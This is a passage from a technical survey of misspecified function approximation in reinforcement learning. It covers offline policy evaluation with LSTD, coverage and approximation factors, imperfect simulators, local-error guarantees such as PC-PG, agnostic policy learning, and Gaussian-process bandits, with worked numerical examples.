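Suppose we now add g as a second feature, with values −1, 0 and 1 in the three states on the first day. Q* is 0.5 + 0.1g on both days, so ε falls to zero. But the class now also contains 0.5 − 0.5g, whose backup has the values 1, 1 and 0. Any linear function of the first day's features misses at least one of these values by 0.25 or more, so the inherent Bellman error rises from 0.1 to at least 0.25. Adding a third feature that singles out state 2 on the first day makes the two-feature class complete, because the first day's features can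 then express any function of the state.

The failure is harmless in a problem this small, because the learner soon finds from the second day's data that the weight on g is positive. The failure matters more when a learner must explore over many steps and choose among functions whose later values it has not yet tested.

The difference between fit and completeness also applies to policy classes. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) studies a learner that can restart from an exploratory distribution of states. Even if that distribution covers the states well and the class contains an optimal policy, a deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class can need a number of trajectories exponential in H. Under that form of coverage, efficient learning still requires the policy class to satisfy a completeness condition.

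A guarantee that depends only on d, H and the error in fitting Q* therefore cannot ensure efficient learning, even when that error is zero. A larger function class, including a non-parametric one, can reduce that error and still lack the structure that its learning algorithm needs.

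## Learning from a fixed dataset: approximation factors and coverage

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must evaluate or choose policies using only a fixed dataset, so it can't test doubtful estimates by experimenting. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *A Tutorial* (2025) points out that driving data, for example, typically come from human drivers. Such data show only what those drivers did, so they contain little about the consequences of serious mistakes.

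Coverage describes how well the dataset includes the states and actions that a policy of interest visits. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), all existing methods based on value functions need both good coverage and a function class that can represent the values of certain policies. When the class can only approximate those values, coverage also affects how much a method amplifies the approximation error ε, even with unlimited data.

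### Evaluating one policy with LSTD

The simplest offline task is to estimate the value of one fixed policy. In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) looked for the smallest possible approximation factor in this task. Their learner returns a linear function of d known features. It has unlimited data, drawn from a distribution μ over states that can differ from the one the policy would generate.

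Ordinary regression would need the total future reward from each state as its target, and records of single steps don't contain it. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) instead looks for weights θ that satisfy the Bellman equation on average, in the sense that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the features:

E[φ(s)(r + γφ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ)] = 0.

These are d linear equations, Aθ = b, with

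A = E[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ] and b = E[φ(s)r].

If A is invertible, the solution is θ = A⁻¹b. In the two-state process where repeated fitting diverges (features 1 and 2, every reward zero), LSTD finds the correct θ = 0 immediately if both states are equally common in the records. But if the second state is twice as common as the first, A is zero at γ = 0.9, and every θ solves the equation.

To see how misspecification affects LSTD, write the true value function as its best linear fit under μ, with weights θ_best, plus a remainder v⊥ that the features can't express. The remainder is uncorrelated with the features, so ordinary regression ignores it. LSTD also looks one step ahead, where the remainder can be correlated with the current features, and this shifts the solution:

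θ_LSTD = θ_best − γA⁻¹E[φ(s)v⊥(s′)].

Amortila and colleagues use this identity to prove that LSTD's root mean squared error under μ is at most

√(1 + (γK/σ)²)

times the error of the best linear function. Here K measures how much a function can grow when one averages it over next states and then fits the result with the features, measuring size by the root mean square under μ. It tends to be large when common states lead to states that are rare in the records. The number σ is the smallest singular value of A after rescaling the features to be uncorrelated and of equal size. It is small when the equations barely determine θ in some direction.

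If μ is the policy's stationary distribution, averaging over next states cannot increase the root mean square. A classical bound by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy then gives a factor of 1/√(1−γ²), which is about 7 at γ = 0.99. For other distributions, the factor has no upper limit.

### Two states that look the same

Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, which repeats forever with no reward. The true values are 1 and 0. The only feature is a constant, so the learner must return a single number for both states. If a fraction p of the records start in state 1 and q = 1 − p in state 2, the best number is p, with a root mean squared error of √(pq). LSTD has A = 1 − γ and b = p, so it returns p/(1−γ), as if the average reward of p continued forever. Its approximation factor is

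√(1 + (p/q)(γ/(1−γ))²).

At γ = 0.9, this gives the following numbers.

| Records from state 2 | Error of the best constant | LSTD's answer | LSTD's error | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 90 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 10 | 9.0 | 900 |

As state 2 becomes rarer, LSTD's answer gets worse even though the best constant fits the records better. In the general bound, σ stays at 0.1 while K = 1/√q grows without limit.

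The example relies on state aliasing, which means the learner sees only a state's features, not the state itself. A second process with the same transitions produces identical records, so no learner can distinguish the two processes from the features. In the second process, the reward in each state is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so both states have value p/(1−γ) and LSTD is exactly right. With p = 0.99, the best answer is 0.99 for the original process and 9.9 for the second, so any single number is at least 4.4 away from one of them.

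In the worst-case norm, the same example is milder. The best constant is now 0.5, with an error of 0.5 however rare state 2 is, and LSTD's error never exceeds 10, so its factor is at most 20. In general, the factor in this norm is at most

1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A),

where σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A. In the example, σ_min(A) is 0.1 and the bound is exactly 20. It doesn't contain K, because a small worst-case error also limits the error in states that the records rarely include.

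Amortila and colleagues also show when another method can do better than LSTD. The table gives the best achievable factors up to constants, mainly for cases where the factors are large.

| Records | What the learner sees | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| may miss some states | states or only features | same as LSTD | same as LSTD |
| include every state | only features | same as LSTD | 2/(1−γ) |
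| include every state | states | 1 | 1 |

A learner that identifies every state can eventually reconstruct the whole process, which explains the factor of 1. A learner gets 2/(1−γ) by treating each distinct feature vector as a state and building a model from the records. This can take far more data than LSTD needs, because the amount grows with the number of distinct feature vectors.

### When the records miss a state

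Offline evaluation can fail even when ε = 0. Suppose state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2, which loops forever and gives an unknown reward r between −1 and 1 at each step. The values of states 1 and 2 are γr/(1−γ) and r/(1−γ), so one feature equal to γ in state 1 and 1 in state 2 fits them exactly. If every record starts in state 1, the data contain no information about r. At γ = 0.9, the value of state 1 could be anything from −9 to 9. For LSTD, A = γ(γ − γ·1) = 0. The records cover the one-dimensional feature space but not state 2, whose reward determines both values.

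*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) shows that evaluating a policy from a fixed dataset can take a number of records exponential in the dimension or the horizon, even when every policy has an exactly linear Q-function and the data represent every direction of feature space well. With a horizon of one step, the same assumptions describe ordinary regression, which needs only polynomially many records. Lattimore and colleagues' simulator method also needs only polynomially many samples when every policy has a linear Q-function, because it chooses which state-action pairs to sample.

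Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, derived an exact formula for how errors grow in fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly applies the policy's Bellman backup and fits the result by least squares. Each round multiplies the existing error in the weights by γL, where, with unlimited data,

L = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φφ′ᵀ],

φ is the feature vector of a recorded state and action, and φ′ is the feature vector of the next state with the action the policy would take there. If γL can enlarge vectors repeatedly, the error grows exponentially with the number of rounds. One way to prevent this is Bellman completeness for the policy in question. Another is a limit on distribution shift: in every direction of feature space, the mean square of φ′ must be less than 1/γ² times that of φ. At γ = 0.99, this allows an increase of only 2%.

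In a simulation with 100 random features, deterministic transitions and exactly linear values, the error grew exponentially over 100 rounds, even though the data covered all directions. Doubling the number of records from 100 to 200 slowed the growth but did not stop it.

Some conditions fall between completeness and almost no distribution shift. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) analyzes LSTD for Q-functions when the true Q-function is exactly linear. It measures coverage in the dynamical system that the features induce, rather than in the original states. Earlier coverage measures for merged states and for Bellman-complete features are special cases of this measure.

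### Experiments with pre-trained features

Random features might be unusually bad, so Wang and colleagues also tested features that a neural network had learned for the task. They used six control tasks from OpenAI Gym, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making simulated robots walk. For each task, they trained an agent online, took its final policy as the one to evaluate, and used the last hidden layer of its value network as features. A linear function of these features should therefore represent the policy's values well.

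The researchers started each dataset with one million steps from the policy itself, then added data from other policies. Adding steps from random behavior increased LSTD's root mean squared error in both tasks below.

| Task | Average true value | No added data | +0.5 million random steps | +1 million | +2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

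Fitted Q-iteration was less stable. In each task, the researchers added a million steps from one of four weaker policies, for a total of 24 combinations. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine of them. In 19, it was larger than the difference in value between the two policies, so the estimate could not reliably show which was better. These errors occurred even though the researchers chose the regularization strength with the smallest true error, which a learner with only offline data cannot do.

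In the experiments with random data, at least a third of the records still came from the evaluated policy, so the density ratio C was at most 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correct importance weights would have given low variance, but such weights are hard to obtain in more realistic datasets. The results are good evidence that learned features don't guarantee stable evaluation. They are weaker evidence about misspecification in particular, because the experiments don't measure ε separately and fitted Q-iteration amplifies noise in the same way. The experiments also cover only two basic evaluation methods.

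Reweighting the records can reduce the instability. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights each regression, and its bound separates errors in the weights from those in the function class. With exact weights and unlimited data, the bound reduces to the approximation error times a factor that resembles the horizon. Errors in the weights add a term that scales with the Bellman error or the approximation error, whichever gives the smaller bound.

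### Ignoring the inputs where candidates agree

The 2024 paper by Amortila and colleagues that described misspecification amplification also proposes a different regression method that removes the amplification by C under one coverage condition. In the two-function example, with ε = 0.05 and C = 100, least squares rejects the candidate that is off by 0.05 everywhere and picks the one that is exact on 99% of the training data but off by almost 0.5 on the test inputs.

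Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. For each candidate f, it finds the rival g with the largest advantage in squared error on those inputs. It then selects the f whose strongest rival has the smallest advantage:

min over f of max over g of (1/n) Σ 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ} × [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²].

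With τ = 3ε = 0.15, the method ignores the 99% of inputs where the two candidates differ by only 0.05. On the remaining 1%, the good candidate is far more accurate, so the method selects it.

The same reasoning works for larger classes. Let f̄ be a candidate within ε of the truth. Where f and f̄ differ by less than 3ε, f is within 4ε of the truth, so it is safe to ignore those inputs. Where they differ by more, f is off by at least 2ε and f̄ by at most ε. No rival can therefore have a real advantage over f̄, and the selected function can't do much worse than f̄ on the inputs that count. For a finite class F, the mean squared error on the test distribution is at most

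17ε² + a term of order C log|F|/n.

With ε = 0.001, C = 10,000 and unlimited data, the typical error is at most 0.0041, whereas least squares can have an error of 0.1. Coverage still determines how many records the method needs, because C multiplies the second term.

To learn a policy offline, Amortila and colleagues insert this regression into an existing algorithm that searches for a function with a small Bellman error. The loss is then at most of order

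ε/(1−γ) + √(C log|F|/n)/(1−γ),

where the usual version of the algorithm has ε√C/(1−γ) as its first term. For γ = 0.99, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001, the first term falls from 1 to 0.01, ignoring constants. Here ε bounds the worst-case error in both realizability and completeness. C is now a concentrability coefficient based on visit frequencies, and it must be finite for every policy that acts greedily on some member of the class.

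Coverage of the features alone is not enough. The Bellman transfer coefficient compares a policy with the data by mean squared Bellman error instead of visit frequency. It is never larger than C and can be finite when C is infinite. If only this coefficient is bounded, every method's worst-case loss is at least of order ε times the coefficient's square root. With linear functions and an optimal experimental design, the coefficient is at most d, which gives ε√d again. The binary tree with one rewarding leaf doesn't contradict the positive result either. In any dataset, some leaf appears in at most a fraction 1/2^(H−1) of the last-level records, so C is exponential in H, and so is the number of records the bound requires.

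If the misspecification is small only on average under the data, no method that returns a member of the class can avoid amplifying it. Disagreement-based regression also appears computationally intractable in general, because the threshold makes its objective neither smooth nor convex.

### A loss proportional to the square root of ε

Few datasets cover every policy the agent might choose. Under single-policy coverage, the agent only has to perform about as well as any policy π* that the data cover well. Algorithms usually achieve this through pessimism, which means that they judge each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind for linear classes. With ε now standing for the inherent Bellman error, its expected loss relative to π*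 is at most

C_π* × poly(d, H) × (√ε + 1/√n),

where C_π* measures how well the data cover the average feature vector of π* at each step.

For ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, a hundred times larger than ε, before multiplying by the other factors. To halve this part of the bound, ε must fall to a quarter of its value. Beyond about 10,000 records, √ε is larger than 1/√n, so more data can reduce the bound by at most half.

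Golowich and Moitra also prove that no algorithm can improve on √ε under these conditions, even with two features, two steps and four actions. A simplified version of their example shows why. At the second step, two actions have features (1, 1−ε/2) and (−1, 1+ε/2). An agent can learn from the data that the reward has a weight of 1 on the second feature, but not whether its weight on the first is 1 or −1. The policy π* chooses between the two actions at random, so its average feature vector is (0, 1), which the data cover, and it earns 1 on average in either case. An agent that acts greedily on the known weight chooses the second action for an extra ε/2. If the unknown weight is 1, that action earns only ε/2, and the agent loses almost 1 compared with π*.

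Choosing at random would solve this problem, so the full construction adds states where the known advantage of one action grows in small steps from ε to about √ε. For ε = 0.0001, there are 100 such steps. Choosing at random at the last step loses about 0.01, so the agent should act greedily there but randomly at the first step. The probability of the better action must therefore rise from 0.5 to about 1 over the 100 steps, an average of 0.005 per step. But neighboring states have almost the same features, and the agent can't tell from the data which of them its first action leads to. The unknown weight can turn a 0.005 difference in behavior between neighbors into a loss of roughly the same size, which is again of order √ε.

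An online agent could try the actions and learn the missing weight, and the online bounds for low inherent Bellman error are indeed linear in ε. The bound for offline value iteration is also linear in ε when the data cover the whole state space.

The algorithm that achieves √ε also relies on randomness, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights before choosing the best action. The noise makes the policy change gradually between similar states, so its Bellman backups are linear up to an error of order ε/σ. But the noise also adds a loss of about σ, and setting σ = √ε makes both terms of order √ε. In the lower bound, π* isn't the optimal policy, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be linear in ε when the data cover the optimal policy.

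*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives partial-coverage guarantees for general function classes, not just linear ones, under Bellman completeness. They include the first sample complexity bound with general function approximation for Conservative Q-Learning, a pessimistic algorithm previously analysed only in the tabular case. But Steier still counts the joint effect of misspecification, coverage and sample size among the hardest open problems. One can check completeness for linear classes by examining the residuals of the fit, but no practical check exists for kernel classes. It is therefore hard to tell whether using a kernel to reduce ε has increased the inherent Bellman error.

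## A model that is wrong only in places: simulators, merged states and local error

In most guarantees so far, ε is the largest error over all states and actions. But a learner's model is often accurate in most places and badly wrong in a few. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) proved that even a simulator with a single wrong state-action pair can be useless if the learner doesn't know which pair is wrong.

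Suppose an agent moves on a grid and the only reward lies behind a long wall. The wall has one gate, and running into the wall anywhere else ends the episode. The simulator matches this world except that it has no gate. Every policy earns zero in the simulator, so planning there gives the agent no reason to prefer one stretch of wall to another, and it must try them one by one, as in the search for one rewarding leaf. In Jiang's formal version, each of, say, a million actions leads to its own state. The agent earns 1 with probability 0.6 in one of these states and 0.5 in the others. A simulator with 0.5 everywhere is wrong at only one state-action pair, yet finding the better action takes on the order of 10^8 trials, as many as without a simulator.

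### Errors on the optimistic side

The simulator without a gate is too pessimistic. The agent expects zero and earns zero, so it never discovers the error. Jiang's condition excludes this simulator by requiring that the best value in the simulator stay at least as high as the real optimum after one corrects any subset of the wrong pairs. Requiring this only before any corrections would be too weak. A simulator with a gate in the wrong place would pass, but once the agent ran into the wall there and corrected the mistake, it would again have a simulator with no gate. A simulator with the real gate and ten imaginary ones meets Jiang's condition, and the agent finds the real gate after correcting at most ten mistakes.

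Under this condition, the agent plans in the simulator, runs the resulting policy in the real world, and stops if the average return is close to the prediction. If it falls short, the policy must be passing through wrong pairs that the agent has not yet corrected. When total reward is at most 1 and the agent tolerates a loss of α, the policy visits such pairs at least α/10 times per episode on average. The agent keeps running it until it has enough data on some pair, replaces the simulated transitions there with the observed frequencies, and plans again. With n wrong pairs, it needs at most on the order of

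n²H⁴/α³

real episodes, up to logarithmic factors, however many states and actions there are. For n = 10, H = 10 and α = 0.1 this is 10^9, which is large but far below the 10^16 state-action pairs of the plant with 50 machines. Pairs whose transition probabilities are off by at most α/(10H²) in total variation, or 0.0001 here, don't count as wrong.

An agent that can't edit the simulator can instead end simulated episodes at pairs where it has found the simulator to be wrong. This lowers H⁴ to H², but the agent gives up any reward that lies beyond those pairs. In both versions, the agent must consult the simulator while it collects data. Jiang proves that data collected beforehand are not enough, even when the simulator meets the condition. For example, the simulator might narrow a million actions down to two, but an agent that collects its data first doesn't know which two to compare.

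### Merging similar states

Jiang acknowledges that assuming only a few wrong pairs can be unrealistic. Errors often affect whole regions, for example under state aggregation, where the learner groups state-action pairs it considers similar and treats each group as one pair. The error ε_z of a group z is the largest difference between any two of its members, either in reward or in next-state probabilities summed over all next states. A well-known bound limits the loss of standard algorithms to at most about max ε_z/(1−γ)², so one bad group anywhere can make the guarantee vacuous.

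Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, replace this maximum with an average over the states that a good policy visits. Choose any comparison policy, and let d* be the distribution of states it visits, discounted by γ. Their algorithm does worse than this policy by at most

2/(1−γ)³ × E over s from d* of [max over a of ε_z(s,a)],

plus a term that shrinks with more data. The number of samples is polynomial in the number of groups.

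Suppose a delivery robot works on a factory floor with a door to a cluttered yard. The groups on the floor have an error of 0.0001. The groups in the yard combine places with nothing in common and have an error of 2, the largest possible. With γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10.

| Merging error | Worst-case bound | PC-PG bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 everywhere | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 2 in the yard, which the comparison policy never enters | 200 | 0.2 |
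| 2 in the yard, where it spends 0.01% of its time | 200 | 0.6 |

When errors are evenly spread, the older bound is smaller by a factor of 20 at γ = 0.9. The PC-PG bound is smaller only if the average error is below (1−γ)/2 times the largest, which is 5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99. The PC-PG bound has an extra factor of the horizon because the algorithm adds exploration bonuses as large as 1/(1−γ) to the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues note that a different construction would avoid this factor. The bound also takes the maximum error over actions, so on the floor the groups must be accurate for every action the robot could take, including opening the door.

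### Why the errors stay local

PC-PG (Policy Cover-Policy Gradient) keeps a list of the policies it has learned so far, called the policy cover. In each round, it adds a bonus to the reward in groups that these policies have rarely visited, then trains a new policy to maximize reward plus bonus. For each training run, it picks a policy from the cover at random, follows it to some state, switches to the policy in training, and records the total reward from then on. It fits these totals by least squares, makes actions with higher fitted values more likely, and collects fresh data for the next fit. When training ends, it adds the new policy to the cover.

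The totals are rewards the agent received, so errors in the yard do not affect the estimates on the floor. Suppose the door leads to a spot from which the robot can earn nothing, but that spot is grouped with another worth 10. If the data contain both equally often, the group's fitted value is 5. With a Bellman backup, opening the door would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If staying inside is worth 4, the robot would go out and earn nothing. In PC-PG, the recorded totals after opening the door average zero, so the robot stays inside. Agarwal and colleagues relate such failures to delusional bias. They conjecture that strong guarantees under misspecification require algorithms that improve a policy gradually, as theirs does.

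The PC-PG experiments tested exploration, not robustness to misspecification. In a problem with two 15-step chains, only one of which ends in the larger reward, PC-PG succeeded in all 20 runs. A standard policy-gradient method with a novelty bonus succeeded in 55% of runs, because it often explored one chain and then failed to explore the other.

### Transfer error

For general linear features, the PC-PG analysis uses the *transfer error*. Fit the weights with unlimited data from the cover, then measure the mean squared error at the states that the comparison policy visits, with actions chosen uniformly at random. If this error is at most e² in every round and there are A actions, the algorithm does worse than the comparison policy by at most

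√(2A) × e/(1−γ),

plus a term that shrinks with more data. With A = 4, γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this is 1.4.

The bound has only one factor of the horizon, but e already includes any amplification caused by the difference between the cover and the comparison policy, so it is not the same as the misspecification error of the class. It is also hard to know in advance because it depends on the cover the algorithm builds.

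Still, the transfer error can be zero when the features are useless in most of the environment. Suppose going left at the start earns 1/2, and going right leads into a binary tree of depth H. If the tree's features are zero in every coordinate used outside it, and otherwise arbitrary, errors in the tree cannot distort the fit elsewhere. PC-PG then finds a policy worth almost 1/2 with polynomially many samples, whereas approximating the environment as a linear MDP would take on the order of 2^H features. PC-PG may still miss a larger reward at one of the leaves.

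### Local error for value-based and model-based methods

Collecting fresh data for every fit is expensive. The best methods of this kind need on the order of 1/α³ samples to get within α of the optimum, compared with 1/α² for methods that reuse old data to fit value functions or models. Li and Yang (2024), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the latter can tolerate local errors too. Their regret over K episodes is of order

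poly(d, H) × (√K + Kε),

where d is the eluder dimension and ε is now a local error. For any function V of the next state, some member of the class must predict r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] well on average over the states and actions that each policy visits. For linear MDPs, the misspecification term is dH²ε per episode. This is the same as in Jin and colleagues' bound, but with the local error in place of the largest one.

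The confidence sets in these algorithms are wide enough to contain the best approximation in the class instead of the truth. Their predictions are nearly optimistic on average over the states that the optimal policy visits, which is enough for the regret bound even if they are not optimistic in every state. The algorithms require ε as an input, but Li and Yang also show how to proceed when it is unknown. The learner tries ε = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, running 1/ε² episodes for each guess. When the average return changes by more than a fixed multiple of the current guess, the guess has become too small, and the learner goes back to the previous policy for the remaining episodes.

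"Local" has a narrower meaning here than for PC-PG, because the average error must be small under every policy, including bad ones. If the robot can walk through the door, some policy spends nearly all its time in the yard, and ε is large. The condition therefore allows large errors only in regions that are hard for any policy to reach. Even there it is demanding, because the mean fourth power of the error must also be at most ε⁴. Suppose no policy spends more than 0.01% of its time in the yard, the error there is 1, and it is negligible elsewhere. The mean error is at most 0.0001, but the mean fourth power can also be 0.0001, so ε may have to be as large as 0.1. Li and Yang's result therefore doesn't refute the conjecture by Agarwal and colleagues.

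### Large errors that keep the best action on top

An agent can also act well with values that are wrong everywhere, as long as the best action still has the highest estimate. Banerjee and Gopalan give an example with two actions, which have rewards of 20 and 18 and a single feature equal to 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. The best linear fit has a maximum error of 8.5, more than four times the gap between the rewards. But without noise, every least-squares weight is a weighted average of 20/3 and 18, the weights that would fit each action alone. The weight is therefore always positive, so the first action always has the higher prediction.

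Subtracting 19 from both rewards makes them 1 and −1 and leaves the decision problem unchanged. The misspecification error falls from 8.5 to 1, but the two weights are now 1/3 and −1. If the second action makes up more than three quarters of the data, the fitted weight is negative, and a greedy learner keeps choosing the worse action. So the size of ε is a poor guide to whether the learner will succeed.

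With d features, Banerjee and Gopalan's condition is that the best action must have the highest prediction under every least-squares fit, however often the learner has tried each action. One can check this by exactly fitting the rewards of every set of d actions with linearly independent features and verifying that each fit ranks the best action first. This is sufficient because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact fits. If the condition holds with some margin for noise, LinUCB and ε-greedy have regret of order √T over T rounds, with no term proportional to ε. The condition explains why standard algorithms sometimes succeed with poor models, but a learner can't use it to predict whether they will, because checking it requires knowing all the rewards. The check can also be very large, with up to 17 trillion sets for 100 actions and 10 features.

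For problems with many steps, they analyze fitted Q-iteration on data from a fixed policy. They require that whenever the weights for one step rank the best action first in every state, the fit for the step before does too. This replaces Bellman completeness with a requirement on choices instead of values, but ranking actions correctly within each state at one step does not always produce correct rankings at the step before. Suppose one action earns 1 more today, the other leads to a state worth 5 more tomorrow, and the function class can express tomorrow's values only with their differences multiplied by a common factor below 1. If the factor is 0.3, the second action still looks better, by 1.5 to 1. If it is 0.1, the second action's advantage tomorrow shrinks to 0.5, so the agent takes the immediate reward, even though it would choose correctly in every state tomorrow.

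### Matching the best policy in a class

Agnostic reinforcement learning drops all assumptions about how well the class fits. The learner gets a class of policies Π and must find one within α of the best policy in Π, which may be far from optimal. The shortfall of that best policy then enters the guarantee only once, with an approximation factor of 1. The difficulty lies in the number of samples. For some classes, as Li's thesis on the subject recounts, any learner needs on the order of

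min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/α²

samples, even with a generative model.

Li introduces the *spanning capacity* to measure which classes are easier. It is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can reach at a single step, in the worst deterministic environment. In the tree with one rewarding leaf, the class with one free sign per level can follow every sequence of actions, so its spanning capacity is 2^H. Linear policies also have an exponentially large spanning capacity. But if each policy takes a default action everywhere except in one state, the spanning capacity is only H + 1, or 31 for H = 30. With a generative model, the number of samples needed is proportional to the spanning capacity, up to factors of H and log|Π|. The upper bound comes from sampling a next state and reward for every pair that some policy in Π can reach, and reusing these samples to evaluate all the policies.

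Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee efficient learning. Li constructs a policy class for which the number of samples needed grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity, and shows that learning is efficient if the class also satisfies a structural condition called the sunflower property. Expert advice helps only if the policy class Π is well specified, meaning that it contains the expert's policy. A learner that can query Q* at any state and action then needs a number of samples polynomial in A, H and log|Π|. Otherwise, the number can grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity.

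Li proves that when the policy class has a large spanning capacity, learning can take exponentially many samples even if the environment has only two underlying states per step, good and bad. In the construction, the agent stays in the good state only by following a secret sequence of actions, and earns a reward only if it completes the sequence. It doesn't see the underlying state. Instead it sees one of 2^H observations for the good state or one of nearly 2^(2H) for the bad one. For H = 30, these are about 10^9 and 10^18 observations, so the agent almost never sees the same one twice and can't tell when it has made a mistake. A generative model doesn't help, because an observation chosen at random almost always belongs to the bad state. Learning is this hard even though a single data distribution could cover every policy in Π with a density ratio of 2.

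A learner can exploit such coverage if it also has a class of value functions that contains Q*. With a simulator that can reset to states the learner has already visited, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the density ratio, the horizon H and the logarithm of the size of the class. The two results are consistent because a class that contains Q* for every version of this problem has a size doubly exponential in H, so its logarithm is exponential in H.

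## Bandits with Gaussian processes: replacing dimension with information gain

In the bounds for linear classes, adding features reduces ε but raises d. Kernel methods allow infinitely many features and limit the size of the weights instead. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analyzed such a method for bandits. Its regret bound has the maximum information gain in place of d.

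One example is a building with a network of temperature sensors. An agent switches on one sensor at a time, gets a noisy reading, and tries to pick the hottest places as often as possible. There may be no short list of features that describes the temperature exactly, but nearby places tend to have similar temperatures, so each reading also gives information about the temperature at nearby sensors.

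### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel k(x,x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. Every kernel is an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) of feature vectors, which may have infinitely many entries. The linear kernel x·x′ uses the coordinates of the input as features. The squared-exponential kernel is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. The parameter ν of a Matérn kernel controls smoothness. At ν = 1/2 the kernel is exp(−r/ℓ), which allows jagged functions. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel.

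The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k contains all weighted sums f(x) = Σ cᵢk(x,zᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ,zⱼ).

The norm limits how quickly a function can change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(k(x,x) − 2k(x,x′) + k(x′,x′)).

For the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and two inputs 0.1 apart, the square root is about 0.1. A function with norm 1 can therefore change by at most 0.1 over that distance. A function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at the other needs a norm of at least 20.

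Mercer's theorem also lets us write the kernel as Σ λₘφₘ(x)φₘ(x′), with eigenvalues λₘ that decrease toward zero. The functions in the RKHS are the sums Σ wₘ√λₘφₘ(x) whose squared norm Σ wₘ² is finite. These functions form a linear model with infinitely many features, in which later features have less and less influence.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Suppose these values have mean zero and covariance k(x,x′), and each observation adds independent noise with variance σ². After t observations y, the value at any input x is normal with mean and variance

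μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

σ_t²(x) = k(x,x) − k_t(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_t(x).

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and k_t(x) contains those between x and the observed inputs. With the same squared-exponential kernel, σ² = 0.1 and a single reading of 1, the estimate at a distance of 0.1 is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.32. At a distance of 3, the estimate is 0.01 and the standard deviation is still almost exactly 1.

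The mean μ_t is also the ridge regression estimate for the kernel's features, with penalty weight σ² on the squared norm, so the formulas are useful even when f is a fixed function rather than a random one. Random draws from a Gaussian process with an infinite-dimensional kernel are rougher than the functions in the kernel's RKHS and almost surely have infinite RKHS norm.

### Maximum information gain

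The information gain from n observations is the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about f. For a Gaussian process, this is

½ log det(I + K/σ²),

with natural logarithms. The maximum information gain γ_n (unrelated to the discount factor γ) is its largest value over all choices of n inputs.

With σ² = 0.1 as before, one observation gives an information gain of ½ log 11 ≈ 1.20. The gain from a second observation depends on where the agent makes it. The last column of the table gives the effective dimension, which is the sum of λ/(λ + σ²) over the eigenvalues λ of K. It roughly counts the directions whose eigenvalues are large relative to the noise variance σ².

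| Second input | det(I + K/σ²) | Information gain | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as the first | 21.0 | 1.52 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 away | 22.0 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| 3 away | 121.0 | 2.40 | 1.82 |

A second reading near the first adds little more information than repeating the first would, while a distant one doubles the total. The difference grows with the number of observations. A thousand readings at one input give an information gain of 4.6, compared with 1,199 for a thousand at unrelated inputs. If all inputs were unrelated, like the leaves of the tree, γ_n would grow in proportion to n and the agent could not generalize.

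Finding the n most informative inputs is NP-hard, but an agent that always picks the input with the largest σ_t(x) obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum information gain γ_n. Since σ_t doesn't depend on the observed values, one can simulate these picks before collecting any data and use their information gain to compute an upper bound on γ_n for a specific problem.

### GP-UCB

The algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), chooses the input with the highest optimistic estimate,

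x_t = the x that maximizes μ_{t−1}(x) + β_tσ_{t−1}(x).

The confidence width β_t is large enough that, with high probability, f(x) is within β_tσ_{t−1}(x) of μ_{t−1}(x) for every x in every round. The best input's optimistic estimate is then at least its true value, and the chosen input's optimistic estimate is at least as high. The chosen input's true value can be lower than its optimistic estimate by at most 2β_tσ_{t−1}(x_t), so this is also the most the agent can lose in round t. Adding up the losses with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a regret of at most

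2β_n √(n Σσ²_{t−1}(x_t)).

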